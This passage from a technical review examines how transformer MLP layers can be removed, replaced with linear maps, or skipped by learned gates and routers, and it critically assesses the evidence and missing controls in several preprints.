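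Concentrating the MLP weights in 10–30% of the layers nearly always made the models worse. A wide layer evidently can't replace a long series of narrower ones. But models with MLP layers only in the middle 70% outperformed the standard layout at every size. In a 40-layer network, this design leaves the first six and last six layers with attention only. The average improvement across tasks, relative to the standard model's scores, was 3.8% for a 12-layer model with 285 million parameters, 1.8% and 3.4% for 570-million-parameter models with 24 and 40 layers, and 1.3% for a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters.

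The best position is less certain than these averages suggest. Among the 40-layer models with 570 million parameters, the best-scoring design had MLP layers in the first 90% of the network, narrowly ahead of the design with them in the middle 70%. The researchers also computed an importance score for each depth, and the first and last layers scored below average. They calculated it by dividing each design's loss equally among all the layers without an MLP, so it can't isolate the effect of any one layer.

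Lad and colleagues found the first block indispensable when they removed it after training, while Ikeda and colleagues got better models by training them without an MLP layer in that block. The experiments also differ because Lad and colleagues removed the first attention layer as well, but the results are compatible. In a trained model, every later layer has adapted to what the first MLP layer supplies. A model trained without that layer develops other ways of doing the same work. Removing a layer after training therefore measures how much that particular model depends on it, which can be a great deal even if the architecture could do without the layer.

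Removing a layer shows how much the model depends on it, which is useful for shrinking an existing model but much less useful for finding out what the layer computes. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with two toy circuits, in which a first component passes on its input u. In the first circuit, a second component always subtracts whatever the first one supplies, so the output is 0. In the second circuit, the second component adds nothing while the first is working and supplies u itself when the first is missing, so the output is u. Removing the first component changes neither circuit's output, even though its contribution was cancelled in the first circuit and was the sole source of the output in the second.

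A large effect is just as ambiguous, because the layer may have supplied information about the text, a constant that later layers rely on, or a correction to the previous layer's output. Comparing zero ablation with optimal ablation helps to identify the constant, because optimal ablation replaces the layer's output with the best constant and so restores only that part. A constant is also the simplest model of what a layer does. The natural next one to try is a linear map, whose output can vary with the text.

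## Replacing an MLP layer with a linear map

A linear replacement substitutes one matrix and one constant vector for an MLP layer, which removes the layer's nonlinearity. The rise in loss therefore measures how much the model's predictions depend on that nonlinearity. Where the loss rises little, the replacement can also be used to cut the layer's computation to an eighth, because the matrix has d² weights and a classic MLP layer has 8d².

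In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured this rise layer by layer in six models, then trained small classifiers to choose which positions should use the replacement. The paper is a single-author preprint that covers models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, and its results don't fully support some of its conclusions.

### Fitting the matrix

Balogh ran each model on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the MLP layer's normalised input x_i and its output y_i at every token. Ridge regression then finds the W and b that minimise

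Σ_i ‖y_i − (x_i W + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

with vectors written as rows and λ = 0.01. The second term stops the weights from growing very large when some inputs are nearly redundant. The solution needs no training. Subtract the means x̄ and ȳ from the data, factor the centred inputs as X = U S Vᵀ (the singular value decomposition, with singular values s_j), and compute

W = V · diag(s_j / (s_j² + λ)) · Uᵀ Y

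b = ȳ − x̄ W

where Y holds the centred outputs. An exact solution matters more here than it might seem. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, another single-author preprint, fitted a linear map to layer 1 of GPT-2 Small in two ways (both preprints number layers from 0). The exact solution explained 95% of the variance in the layer's output. Gradient descent had reached only about 25% after 3,000 steps, because the inputs are nearly redundant and one output feature varies about a hundred times as much as the median one. A researcher who trains a linear replacement and stops early can mistake slow training for nonlinearity.

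Even the exact fit isn't the linear replacement that worsens predictions least. It minimises the error in the layer's output, not the loss on the next token. The 10,000 tokens used for the fit are also few for a model like Pythia-2.8B, whose MLP layers have 2,560 inputs. Under textbook assumptions, the squared error on new text would be about a third higher than that of the best matrix. Balogh's figures are therefore upper estimates of how much a linear map must worsen predictions.

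### The cost of replacing one layer

With the matrix in place at every position, Balogh measured perplexity on other text from the same collection.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | layer 8: +1.6% | layer 23: +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | layer 5: +0.38% | layer 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5: +8.6% | layer 2: +117.9% |
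| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12: +3.1% | layer 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6: +7.4% | layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10: +1.9% | layer 0: +513.2% |

The increases in perplexity range from 0.38% (0.004 nats per token) to 513% (1.8 nats per token), and the largest leaves the model useless. The row for GPT-2 Medium leaves out layer 0, whose replacement Balogh calls catastrophic. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the smallest increase from replacing any tested layer is about 8%, although Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the increase is under 4%.

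Two models with more than 30 layers were tested at every layer. Replacing any single MLP layer in GPT-2 Large raises perplexity by at most 3.7%, while in Pythia-2.8B the increase is small for layers 7–15 and large at both ends. Balogh suggests that GPT-2 is easier to linearise because its attention layer runs before the MLP layer and has already combined information from other positions, whereas the two run in parallel in Pythia. Whipp's results suggest this is not the whole explanation, because the small model llama-160m also runs attention first, yet replacing its layer 0 raised perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. Balogh mentions another possible cause, which is that Pythia uses a method of encoding token positions that GPT-2 lacks. Llama uses this method too. Neither Balogh nor Whipp compared two models that differ in only one of these respects.

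Balogh does not report how much removing the same layers worsens predictions, so the low figures for replacing them are hard to interpret. Suppose replacing a layer worsens predictions by 2%. If removing it worsens them by 30%, the linear map reproduces nearly all of the layer's useful effect. If removing it worsens them by only 2.5%, the model barely needs the layer, and the experiment provides little evidence about nonlinearity. Mean ablation would be the best comparison, since the fitted map already contains the mean output.

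### Low cost and good fit are different things

Whipp measured how linear the layers are, by checking how well the matrix reproduces the layer's output on text left out of the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here ŷ is the matrix's output. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always predicting the mean. All three models in the table have 12 layers and vectors of length 768.

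| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, a linear map leaves 60–80% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained. Pythia-160M is more linear than GPT-2 Small in most layers, although Balogh found that linearising layers worsened predictions more in the Pythia models. GPT-2 and Pythia use the same activation function, so the difference comes from training or from other parts of the design. The layer-by-layer results hardly changed when Whipp repeated the measurement on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical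 puzzles (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with the Wikipedia results).

Even a linear map with a high R² can raise perplexity a lot. The fit for layer 0 of llama-160m has an R² of 0.96, but replacing that layer nearly tripled perplexity. The fit for layer 0 of GPT-2 Small has an R² of only 0.79, and replacing that layer added 2.6 points to a perplexity of about 64. Error from an early layer reaches every later layer, and it raises perplexity much more in some models than in others. R² also weights each output feature by its variance. The fit for layer 2 of GPT-2 Small has an R² of 0.996, but one direction accounts for almost all of it, and the median feature has an R² of 0.16.

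Balogh writes that a linear map captures more than 96% of an MLP layer's effect in the middle of the network. That figure must refer to perplexity, because the preprint reports no R² for any layer. If the middle layers of the larger GPT-2 models resemble those of GPT-2 Small, most of their computation is nonlinear but has little influence on the average prediction.

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions mainly because they measured different things. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) fitted a matrix to each MLP layer of BERT on almost 900,000 tokens, and the matrices left 30–60% of the variance unexplained. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported linearity scores near 0.99, but they compared the entire residual stream before and after a block, and most of that stream passes through unchanged.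 If the vector the block adds accounts for 1% of the variance, the score is at least 0.99 however nonlinear the block is. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the incoming stream, linearity dropped markedly.

There is little evidence for larger models. In two layers of TinyLlama, a gated model with 1.1 billion parameters, Whipp got an R² of only 0.04–0.07, and replacing either layer raised perplexity by 15–26%. The median output feature had a negative R². With enough data, the best linear map predicts a feature at least as well as its mean does, so the negative value suggests that the map was fitted on too few tokens for its 2,048 inputs. The layers are therefore probably more linear than these figures imply. Whipp treats the result as only a rough indication.

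The part of the MLP layer's output that the linear map misses doesn't have a simple form either. Whipp added products of pairs of input features to the linear map, and R² rose by less than 0.01 in the median layer. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) tested polynomials of up to the seventh degree on the tokens where the remainder was largest. They explained at most 6% of the remainder in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and 26% in layer 11.

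### A gate that chooses the positions

An average cost of 2% may hide many positions where the matrix does no harm and a few where it does a lot. Balogh tried to separate them with a gate. At each of 25,000 to 50,000 positions, the cost of going linear is

δ = L_lin − L_full

where L_full is the log loss with the original layer and L_lin the log loss with the matrix. Balogh labelled a position "linear OK" if its δ was at or below the median, and "needs the MLP" otherwise. A logistic classifier then learned to predict the label from the MLP layer's input:

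g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + c)))

The matrix replaces the layer wherever g(x) exceeds 0.5. This gate has only d + 1 parameters and is computed from the whole input vector. Balogh also tried three larger gates, but they gave no consistent improvement.

The classifier is weak, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61. AUC is the probability that it ranks a random "linear OK" position above a random "needs the MLP" position, and random guessing gives 0.5. Yet in the GPT-2 models, the gated layers used the matrix at 25–56% of positions with less than 1% extra perplexity. At 4 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, perplexity was slightly lower than in the original model. The largest improvement was 0.25%, measured on 12,000 tokens with the best of several gates chosen for each layer, which favours gates that did well by chance.

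The distribution of δ explains why such a poor classifier can do so little damage. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ is 0.003 nats and the 95th percentile is 0.45 nats, enough to cut the correct token's probability by more than a third. The 5% of positions with the largest δ therefore add at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 nats to the average loss. Replacing a layer at this depth at every position raises perplexity by about 1.6–2.5%, which is an increase in average loss of 0.016–0.025 nats. So that 5% of positions accounts for roughly the entire average increase, and the gains and losses at the other positions cancel out.

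AUC counts every misranked pair equally, whether the mistake raises the loss by a thousandth of a nat or a whole one. Most of the gate's mistakes fall on positions where the choice hardly matters. Balogh goes further and likens the gate to a fraud detector that catches the rare, expensive cases. The training labels don't support that comparison very well, because they put a position just above the median in the same class as one where the loss rises by a full nat. They also split the data in half, which pushes the gate towards using the matrix about half the time. The share of positions sent to the matrix therefore depends partly on the labelling rule and doesn't measure how much of the model's nonlinearity is unnecessary.

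### What a random gate would cost

Any gate that leaves the original layer in place at 60% of positions will do less damage than replacing it everywhere. To show that the signal itself helps, a gate has to beat a rate-matched random gate, which uses the matrix at the same share of positions but picks them by chance. If full replacement multiplies perplexity by 1 + C, and the effects at different positions simply add up, a random gate with rate r should raise perplexity by

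(1 + C)^r − 1 ≈ rC

For C = 2% and r = 40%, that is about 0.8%. Balogh's gates in GPT-2 Medium used the matrix at 39.9% of positions on average, and fully replacing any one of layers 2–15 degrades predictions by 1.6–2.5%. Random gates at those layers should therefore degrade predictions by 0.6–1.0%, which is about the same as the headline result of a large share of linear computation with under 1% degradation.

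Balogh did not run this control. The "Random" column in the comparison of gates contains only the AUC of 0.500 that any random gate has by definition. But for layer 0, the preprint reports how much full and gated replacement worsen predictions in four models, along with the gate's rate, so the estimate can be compared with the real result.

| Layer 0 of | Matrix everywhere | Gate's rate | Random gate (estimate) | Balogh's best gate |
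|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +1.77% | 53.5% | +0.94% | +0.43% |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | 18.0% | +2.85% | +1.57% |
| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | 34.9% | +3.22% | +1.29% |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | 8.2% | +1.99% | +0.13% |

In GPT-2 Large, the gate reduces the degradation from 1.77% to 0.43%. The random gate would achieve an estimated 62% of that reduction, and 76–93% of the reduction in the Pythia models, so most of the reduction requires no information about the input. The trained gates still cause only about half the degradation estimated for the random gate in two models, 40% of it in Pythia-410M, and a fifteenth of it in Pythia-1B, where the gate used the matrix at only one position in twelve. This suggests that the input vector carries some information about where the matrix can be used with little degradation.

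The estimate may be too high or too low. Replacing the layer at one position also affects later positions through attention, so half as many replacements may not do half the damage. Balogh's definition of δ doesn't specify whether the matrix also replaced the layer at earlier positions when L_lin was measured. Running the model with a few random gates would settle the matter and take almost no compute. *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling* (2023) made this kind of comparison for models trained from the start to skip layers at some tokens, and its learned gates did significantly better than random ones at the same rate. But those models had adapted to their gates, whereas Balogh added gates to models that were already trained.

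### Token identity or context

The gate's direction correlated with whether a token was a function word such as "the" or "of", but this correlation did not help predict δ. It had initially seemed to suggest that the need for nonlinearity depended on the token, which would have let engineers replace the gate with a list of tokens made in advance.

Balogh then split the MLP input x into the token's embedding e and the remainder c = x − e, which contains what earlier layers have added, and trained a separate gate on each. These are the AUC values for GPT-2 Medium:

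| Layer | Full input | Token embedding only | Remainder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 |

The remainder alone does as well as the full input, but the embedding-only gate is almost as good at layers 1 and 12, and only layer 23 shows a clear gap. Balogh's conclusion that the need for nonlinearity is "fully contextual" is therefore too strong. The remainder also depends on token identity, since the earlier layers computed it partly from the token itself. An additional gate based on "token type", which the methods section does not define, scored 0.607 at layer 23.

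A test on new text gives better evidence. Balogh listed 221 tokens that appeared at least ten times in one part of WikiText-103 and had an average δ above 0.05 nats at layer 12. Of these "No-Fly" tokens, 149 also appeared in other Wikipedia articles. Only 47 of those still exceeded the threshold, and 40 had a negative average δ, meaning the matrix predicted better than the original layer. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.041. On LAMBADA, a test set of passages from novels, 100 of the listed tokens appeared and 22 still exceeded the threshold, with a correlation of −0.062. For example, the average δ of the token "side" fell from 0.42 to 0.08.

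A list like this is useless for deciding where to skip the nonlinearity. It is less certain that token identity has no influence at all, because the averages are noisy. With 5% of positions at 0.45 nats or more, the standard deviation of δ is at least 0.1, so an average over ten occurrences has a standard error of at least 0.03. That is over half the threshold, so many tokens must have made the list by chance. This selection would lower the correlation even if tokens differed by a small, stable amount.

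Two other attempts to predict δ failed. Thirteen features, including word frequency, part of speech and position, explained at most 1.3% of its variance at the three layers tested. When Balogh sorted residual stream vectors into 20 clusters, no cluster was consistently safe or unsafe to process with the matrix. This evidence excludes simple rules based on the token, but it doesn't show that context predicts δ well, because a gate with access to all of the context reached an AUC of only 0.61.

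### Replacing several layers at once

Balogh estimates that GPT-2 Medium with one gate per layer could save about 35% of its MLP computation and 21% of all computation. But the preprint doesn't report the model's perplexity with all its gates switched on, or any measured gain in speed. That perplexity can't be inferred from the single-layer results. Replacing any one of layers 4–15 raises perplexity by less than 3%, so replacing all twelve would raise it by at most 43% if the effects were independent, but the measured increase was 246%. One likely reason is that each replaced layer changes the inputs of the next, and the errors build up.

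Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, replaced the activation function throughout the MLP layers of Falcon-7B with a straight line, so that each layer's two matrices merge into one. The model's accuracy on LAMBADA, where it has to supply the last word of a passage, fell from 75% to zero. Their own method fits a straight line to each neuron separately. About 65% of a neuron's inputs fall within a fifth of its range, so a line fitted to that part is usually accurate, and a small predictor identifies the neurons that need the original function. This method removed 80% of the MLP weights and reduced accuracy by 10.9%.

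Models trained without the nonlinearity do far better than models that have it removed after training. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *AERO*, trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on computer code with no nonlinearity in any MLP layer. Its perplexity was 25.6% higher than the standard design's, a serious loss but much smaller than the 246% increase from linearising half the layers of a trained model. The rest of the network can learn to make up for much of what is missing, as in Ikeda and colleagues' models without some MLP layers.

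Replacing a layer with a linear map still harms predictions much less than skipping it. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Routing in LLMs*, gave every attention and MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B a small linear substitute and trained gates to choose between the layer and the substitute at each token. With a quarter of the computations replaced, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.33 to 9.43. With an otherwise similar method that skips the computations, it rose to 20.76. Attention accounted for 71.4% of the replaced computations, so only about one MLP computation in seven was replaced. This agrees with the removal experiments, in which removing MLP layers harmed Llama models more than removing attention layers. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces a run of neighbouring blocks with a single matrix and merges it into the MLP layer just before them, so the shortened model needs no extra components.

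### Fine-tuning after the replacement

Balogh claims that some MLP layers in GPT-2 Medium are "actively harmful", based on experiments that linearise layers and then train the rest of the model. In the first experiment, Balogh replaced middle layers one at a time, starting with layer 12 and working outwards, and trained the remaining layers for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity was 9.3% below the original with two layers linear, equal to the original with five, and 72% above it with twelve.

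This experiment had no control in which the model received the same training but kept its MLP layers. GPT-2's training data left out Wikipedia, so almost any training on Wikipedia articles will lower its perplexity on them. Whipp measured this effect in GPT-2 Small, which started with a perplexity of about 64. After 200 steps of training a linear replacement for layer 1, perplexity was 6.9 points lower than the untouched model's. After the same number of steps on the original MLP layer, it was 20.7 points lower.

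In a larger experiment, Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10–13 with matrices and trained on up to 117.9 million tokens, this time with a control. The gated version restored the original MLPs alongside the matrices, and training adjusted only the gates that set the mix of the two.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10–13 linear, before training | +17.9% | +36.7% |
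| Layers 10–13 linear, 2,000 steps | −10.2% | +38.6% |
| Layers 10–13 linear, further training | −13.5% | not reported |
| Original layers, same training budget as the gated version | −14.8% | not reported |
| Layers 10–13 with gates | −17.3% | +19.7% |

The model with purely linear layers never matched the control, which contradicts the claim that the nonlinear layers were harmful. Only the gated version outperformed the control, with a perplexity about 3% lower, but it keeps all of the original MLP layers and adds four matrices and 262,000 trained gate parameters. Its advantage may come from combining two different estimates of each layer's output, or from the added capacity. A control with gates and a different kind of second path could distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the training runs would also help, since the preprint gives only one figure for each version.

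Linearisation raised perplexity on LAMBADA by 36.7% before any training, twice the rise on Wikipedia text. The matrices had been fitted only to Wikipedia and evidently generalised poorly to fiction. In the preprint, Balogh nevertheless attributes the losses on LAMBADA to training on Wikipedia and calls them "not a linearization artifact". Specialisation on Wikipedia probably did add to the damage later, because the increase in perplexity fell to 23.7% at step 200 of training and then grew to 43.3% by step 800. Without a LAMBADA score for the control, we can't tell how much of the final increase each cause explains.

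## Intervening only where an internal signal fires

Balogh's logistic gate computed a score from an MLP layer's input and used it to decide where a linear map could replace the layer. Other internal quantities can also act as the trigger signal, such as the number of active neurons in a chosen group, the output of a small trained network or the size of a single activation. To find out whether a signal picks out positions where the layer matters, researchers read its value s at every position, intervene on the layer and compare the effects:

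E(s) = average of (L_without − L_with) over the positions where the signal equals s

Here L_with is the log loss with the layer intact, and L_without is the log loss after the intervention. If E(s) is the same for every s, the signal does not help choose positions, however important the layer is. If E(s) varies, intervening only where E(s) is low does less damage than intervening at the same number of random positions.

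### Seven neurons in the last MLP layer

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March 2026), Balogh applied this design to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Like its April follow-up, the paper is a single-author preprint that tests removal on Wikipedia text in one layer of one small model.

Balogh fitted a linear map to the layer and measured the length of the difference between the map's output and the layer's at each position. A neuron counted as firing if its activation was above 0.1. Seven neurons fired at 75–99% of the most linear quarter of positions but at only 16–26% of the least linear twentieth. Balogh calls them consensus neurons and uses the number that fire, from 0 to 7, as the signal. An eighth neuron, number 2123, fires at 94.7% of the positions where none of the seven fires and at 0.5% of those where all of them do.

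Balogh then zeroed the layer's output and grouped about 499,000 next-token losses by the signal at the position where the model made the prediction.

| Neurons firing | Share of positions | Perplexity with the layer | Perplexity without it | Increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 0.414 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 0.338 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 0.315 |
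| 3 | 5.2% | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 0.290 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 0.238 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 0.222 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 0.206 |
| 7 | 25.9% | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 0.212 |

Removing the layer raises log loss by 0.36 nats where no consensus neuron fires and by 0.10 nats where all seven do. KL divergence falls by half over the same range but rises slightly at the last step, so the decline isn't quite the "monotonic" one that Balogh describes.

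The last layer is convenient for this test because no attention layer follows it, so removing its output at one position can't affect the prediction at any other, and no later layer can compensate for the loss. The effects at different positions therefore add up, and a gate's overall effect can be calculated from the table. Skipping the layer only where all seven neurons fire would raise overall perplexity by 2.5%, compared with an average of 4.1% for skipping it at an equal share of random positions. Gating on the signal would thus do almost 40% less damage than gating at random, though Balogh did not make this comparison.

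Positions where none of the seven neurons fire account for only about 5% of the total rise in loss, because there are so few of them. Positions where six or seven fire account for 42%.

### Whether the layer does harm where all seven fire

Balogh concludes that at full consensus the layer's contribution is "noise" and that skipping the layer would help at these positions. As evidence, Balogh reports that the layer on average multiplies the correct token's probability by 1.15 where none of the seven neurons fires and by 0.85 where all of them do. The ratio drops below 1 once four neurons fire. The follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), measures the change as a difference. The layer adds 0.187 to the correct token's mean probability at the lowest consensus level and subtracts 0.020 at the highest.

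But removing the layer at full consensus raises perplexity by 10.1%, so the layer still improves log loss there. Both results can hold at once. Suppose the layer lowers the correct token's probability from 0.60 to 0.57 at 90% of positions and raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 at the other 10%. The mean probability falls by 0.023, yet log loss improves by 0.115 nats, and removing the layer would raise perplexity by 12%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to Balogh's measurements. A layer that makes the model less overconfident would have this kind of effect.

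The follow-up's figures also show why mean probability is the wrong basis for the decision. Removing the layer everywhere raises perplexity by 16.9%, even though the layer lowers the correct token's probability by an average of 0.010 over all eight levels. Top-1 accuracy supports the same conclusion as log loss. At full consensus, Balogh counted 7,674 positions where the layer moved the correct token into first place and 3,530 where it moved it out, a net gain of about five percentage points. The correct token's mean rank worsens by 4.9 places, but a few very large changes can dominate a mean rank.

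A weaker version of the claim still holds. KL divergence measures the increase in log loss on the model's own text, if Balogh computed it in the usual direction. The increase on real text is nearly as large where none of the seven fires (0.36 nats, against a KL divergence of 0.41), but less than half as large where all seven fire (0.10 against 0.21). The layer still changes the predictions where all seven fire, but the change helps less on real text, relative to its size.

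### Why the lowest group shrank

In March, 2.3% of positions had no consensus neuron firing. In April the share was 0.1% (206 of 204,800), although the model, the text collection and the seven consensus neurons were the same.

| Neurons firing | Share, March | Share, April | Layer's effect on mean probability, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.1% | +0.187 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.4% | +0.094 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.5% | +0.045 |
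| 3 | 5.2% | 3.1% | +0.030 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 6.2% | +0.014 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 16.7% | −0.004 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 34.0% | −0.014 |
| 7 | 25.9% | 38.1% | −0.020 |

The most likely cause is a change in the definition of firing. In March a neuron counted as firing if its activation was above 0.1, and in April if the absolute value of its activation was above 0.1. GELU outputs values between −0.1 and about −0.17 for inputs between roughly −1.5 and −0.25, so a neuron in that range counts as firing only under the April definition. This would move positions towards the higher levels, as in the table. It would also explain why neuron 2123 fired at 11.3% of positions in March and 70.9% in April.

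Some details still don't fit. Balogh describes a large cluster of activations of neuron 2123 near 0.3. GELU's negative outputs never reach that magnitude, and the March threshold would have counted these activations as firing. The April preprint states that this neuron's activation exceeds 1.0 at 11.3% of positions, but the March preprint gives 6.2% for that threshold and 11.3% for a threshold of 0.1. Applying both definitions to the same text would resolve this. Until then, the 43.3% increase in perplexity and the 0.187 gain in probability describe different sets of positions, even though both are labeled "0 of 7". The conflict between perplexity and probability at full consensus doesn't depend on the change in definition, because the March preprint reports both for the same positions.

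The two preprints also differ on which tokens are in each group. In the March preprint, Balogh described the lowest group as function words such as "a" and "the", and wrote that its perplexity was low (5.4) because the next token is easy to predict after them. That is hard to believe, since almost any noun can follow "the". In the April preprint, paragraph breaks and rare word fragments made up 27% of the lowest group, and function words and punctuation dominated the highest. Fragments would explain the low perplexity better, because the rest of a word is often obvious from its beginning.

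### Sorted positions

Balogh controlled where the layer was removed but not where the neurons fired, so the tokens, contexts and difficulty of the positions vary greatly between levels. With the layer intact, perplexity ranges from 5.4 to 49.3 across levels. Part of the gradient in damage may come from token type. If word fragments depend most on the last layer, and the seven neurons tend to be silent on fragments, a list of fragments might predict the damage as well as the neurons do.

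Balogh writes that the link between consensus and predictability holds after controlling for token frequency. As evidence, Balogh reports that the model's highest probability before the layer rises from 0.057 at the lowest consensus level to 0.249 at the highest, but this comparison doesn't hold frequency constant. It suggests another possible explanation, that the layer matters more where the model is still unsure. Comparing occurrences of the same token at different consensus levels would test the claim directly.

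The amount removed also differs. The layer's output vector has an average length of 194 where none of the seven neurons fires and 70 where all of them do, and removing a longer vector will usually change the prediction more. Balogh picked the seven neurons because they separate positions with a small nonlinear output from those with a large one, so some link between firing and length was built in. Showing that the signal adds anything beyond length would require comparing positions where the output is equally long.

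Balogh compared the chosen neurons with 1,000 random sets, each with seven neurons that fire often and one that fires rarely. In the chosen set, the rare neuron's firing rate changes by 94.3 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels, compared with at most 53.5 points in any random set. Only ten random sets had a larger ratio of output lengths than the chosen set. The signal is supposed to explain how the damage from removal varies with the count, but Balogh did not measure this relationship in the random sets. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, Balogh tested neurons with the same index numbers, which are unrelated to the original ones, so the failure to find the pattern there does not show whether larger models have a similar signal.

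Balogh also argues that eight yes-or-no firing values predict where the layer is highly nonlinear as well as the full activations do, with an accuracy of 79.2% against 78.8%. But only a quarter of all positions were in the highly nonlinear group, so always answering "no" would score 75%. Both predictors are weak, so their similar accuracy is poor evidence that the decision is binary. The full activations were clearly better at predicting the length of the layer's output (an R² of 0.36 against 0.22).

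Setting neuron 2123 to zero hardly changes perplexity, so the neuron is best understood as an indicator of where the layer matters, with little influence of its own.

### Routers that learn where to skip

A router is a small trainable gate that determines, for each token, whether a layer runs. *SkipGPT* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts one in front of every attention and MLP layer of three Llama models. Each router multiplies the residual stream vector x by a two-column matrix to get a "skip" score and a "run" score, and the layer runs only if the "run" score is higher. If the router skips an MLP layer, x passes on unchanged.

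A hard choice between two options has no useful gradient, so the researchers added random noise to the two scores during training and used a smooth approximation of the choice to compute the gradients. They kept the model's own weights fixed and minimised

L = L_LM + 8 · |T − r|

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, r is the share of layer computations skipped and T is the target share. Balogh's logistic gate learned from labels that split positions at the median cost. These routers learn from the loss itself, so an expensive mistake counts for more than a cheap one.

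Zhao and colleagues compared the routers with the method of He, Sun and colleagues, which removes the same attention and MLP layers at every token. With both methods, the model skipped about a quarter of its weights per token. The figures are perplexities on WikiText-2. Fine-tuning here means training small additions to the weights after the cuts.

| Model | Intact | Fixed layers removed | Routers | Fixed layers removed, fine-tuned | Routers, fine-tuned |
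|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 29.19 | 7.81 | 9.04 | 5.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 13.31 | 6.78 | 5.58 | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 32.32 | 16.47 | 14.32 | 7.10 |

The routers do much better in every row, but this doesn't prove that they choose the right tokens. They also learned how often to skip each layer, over 10,000 training steps, while the fixed method ranked layers by a similarity score computed on 100 samples. A router might beat the fixed method just by skipping dispensable layers often and important ones rarely, regardless of the token. Comparing the routers with a random gate that skips each layer at the same rate would isolate the benefit of choosing tokens, but Zhao and colleagues did not report this comparison.

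These results also combine attention and MLP layers. Zhao and colleagues found that the routers in Llama-2-13B skipped attention more than MLP layers at every target share, which agrees with the removal experiments. As the context grew longer, the routers used attention more and MLP layers less. The researchers suggest that the model relies on its MLP layers early in a text to identify the task. They measured this change in 50 text samples with one set of routers, so it describes only what those routers learned to do. Removing MLP layers early and late in a text and comparing the losses would test the idea directly.

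The effects on perplexity and task accuracy again differed in size. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B with the routers kept 95% of its average accuracy on seven reasoning tests, but its perplexity rose to 2.6 times the original value.

Han and colleagues used routers that choose between running a layer and replacing it with a small linear substitute, and compared this with skipping layers. In their main comparison, the routers decided how to divide the cuts between attention and MLP layers. In a second comparison, which fixed the share cut at 25% for both types, perplexity after fine-tuning was 9.49 with substitutes and 11.40 with skipping, so the advantage of substitutes doesn't come only from cutting more attention. With 70% of computations replaced and no fine-tuning of the model, however, perplexity was 88.2, compared with 52.8 for skipping with fine-tuning.

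The size of the advantage is uncertain because the two teams got very different results from SkipGPT. On Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 69.3% on the same seven tests, and Han and colleagues reported 51.2%. Zhao and colleagues measured the skipped quarter by weights, and Han and colleagues measured it by layer computations. This makes the gap more puzzling. Attention layers have fewer weights and the routers skip them more often, so skipping a quarter of the weights means skipping more than a quarter of the computations. Zhao and colleagues also describe a router with a single linear step, whereas Han and colleagues used two-layer routers with 1,024 hidden units each. If the larger routers trained badly, the substitutes were compared with a weak baseline.

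### Thresholds inside the layer

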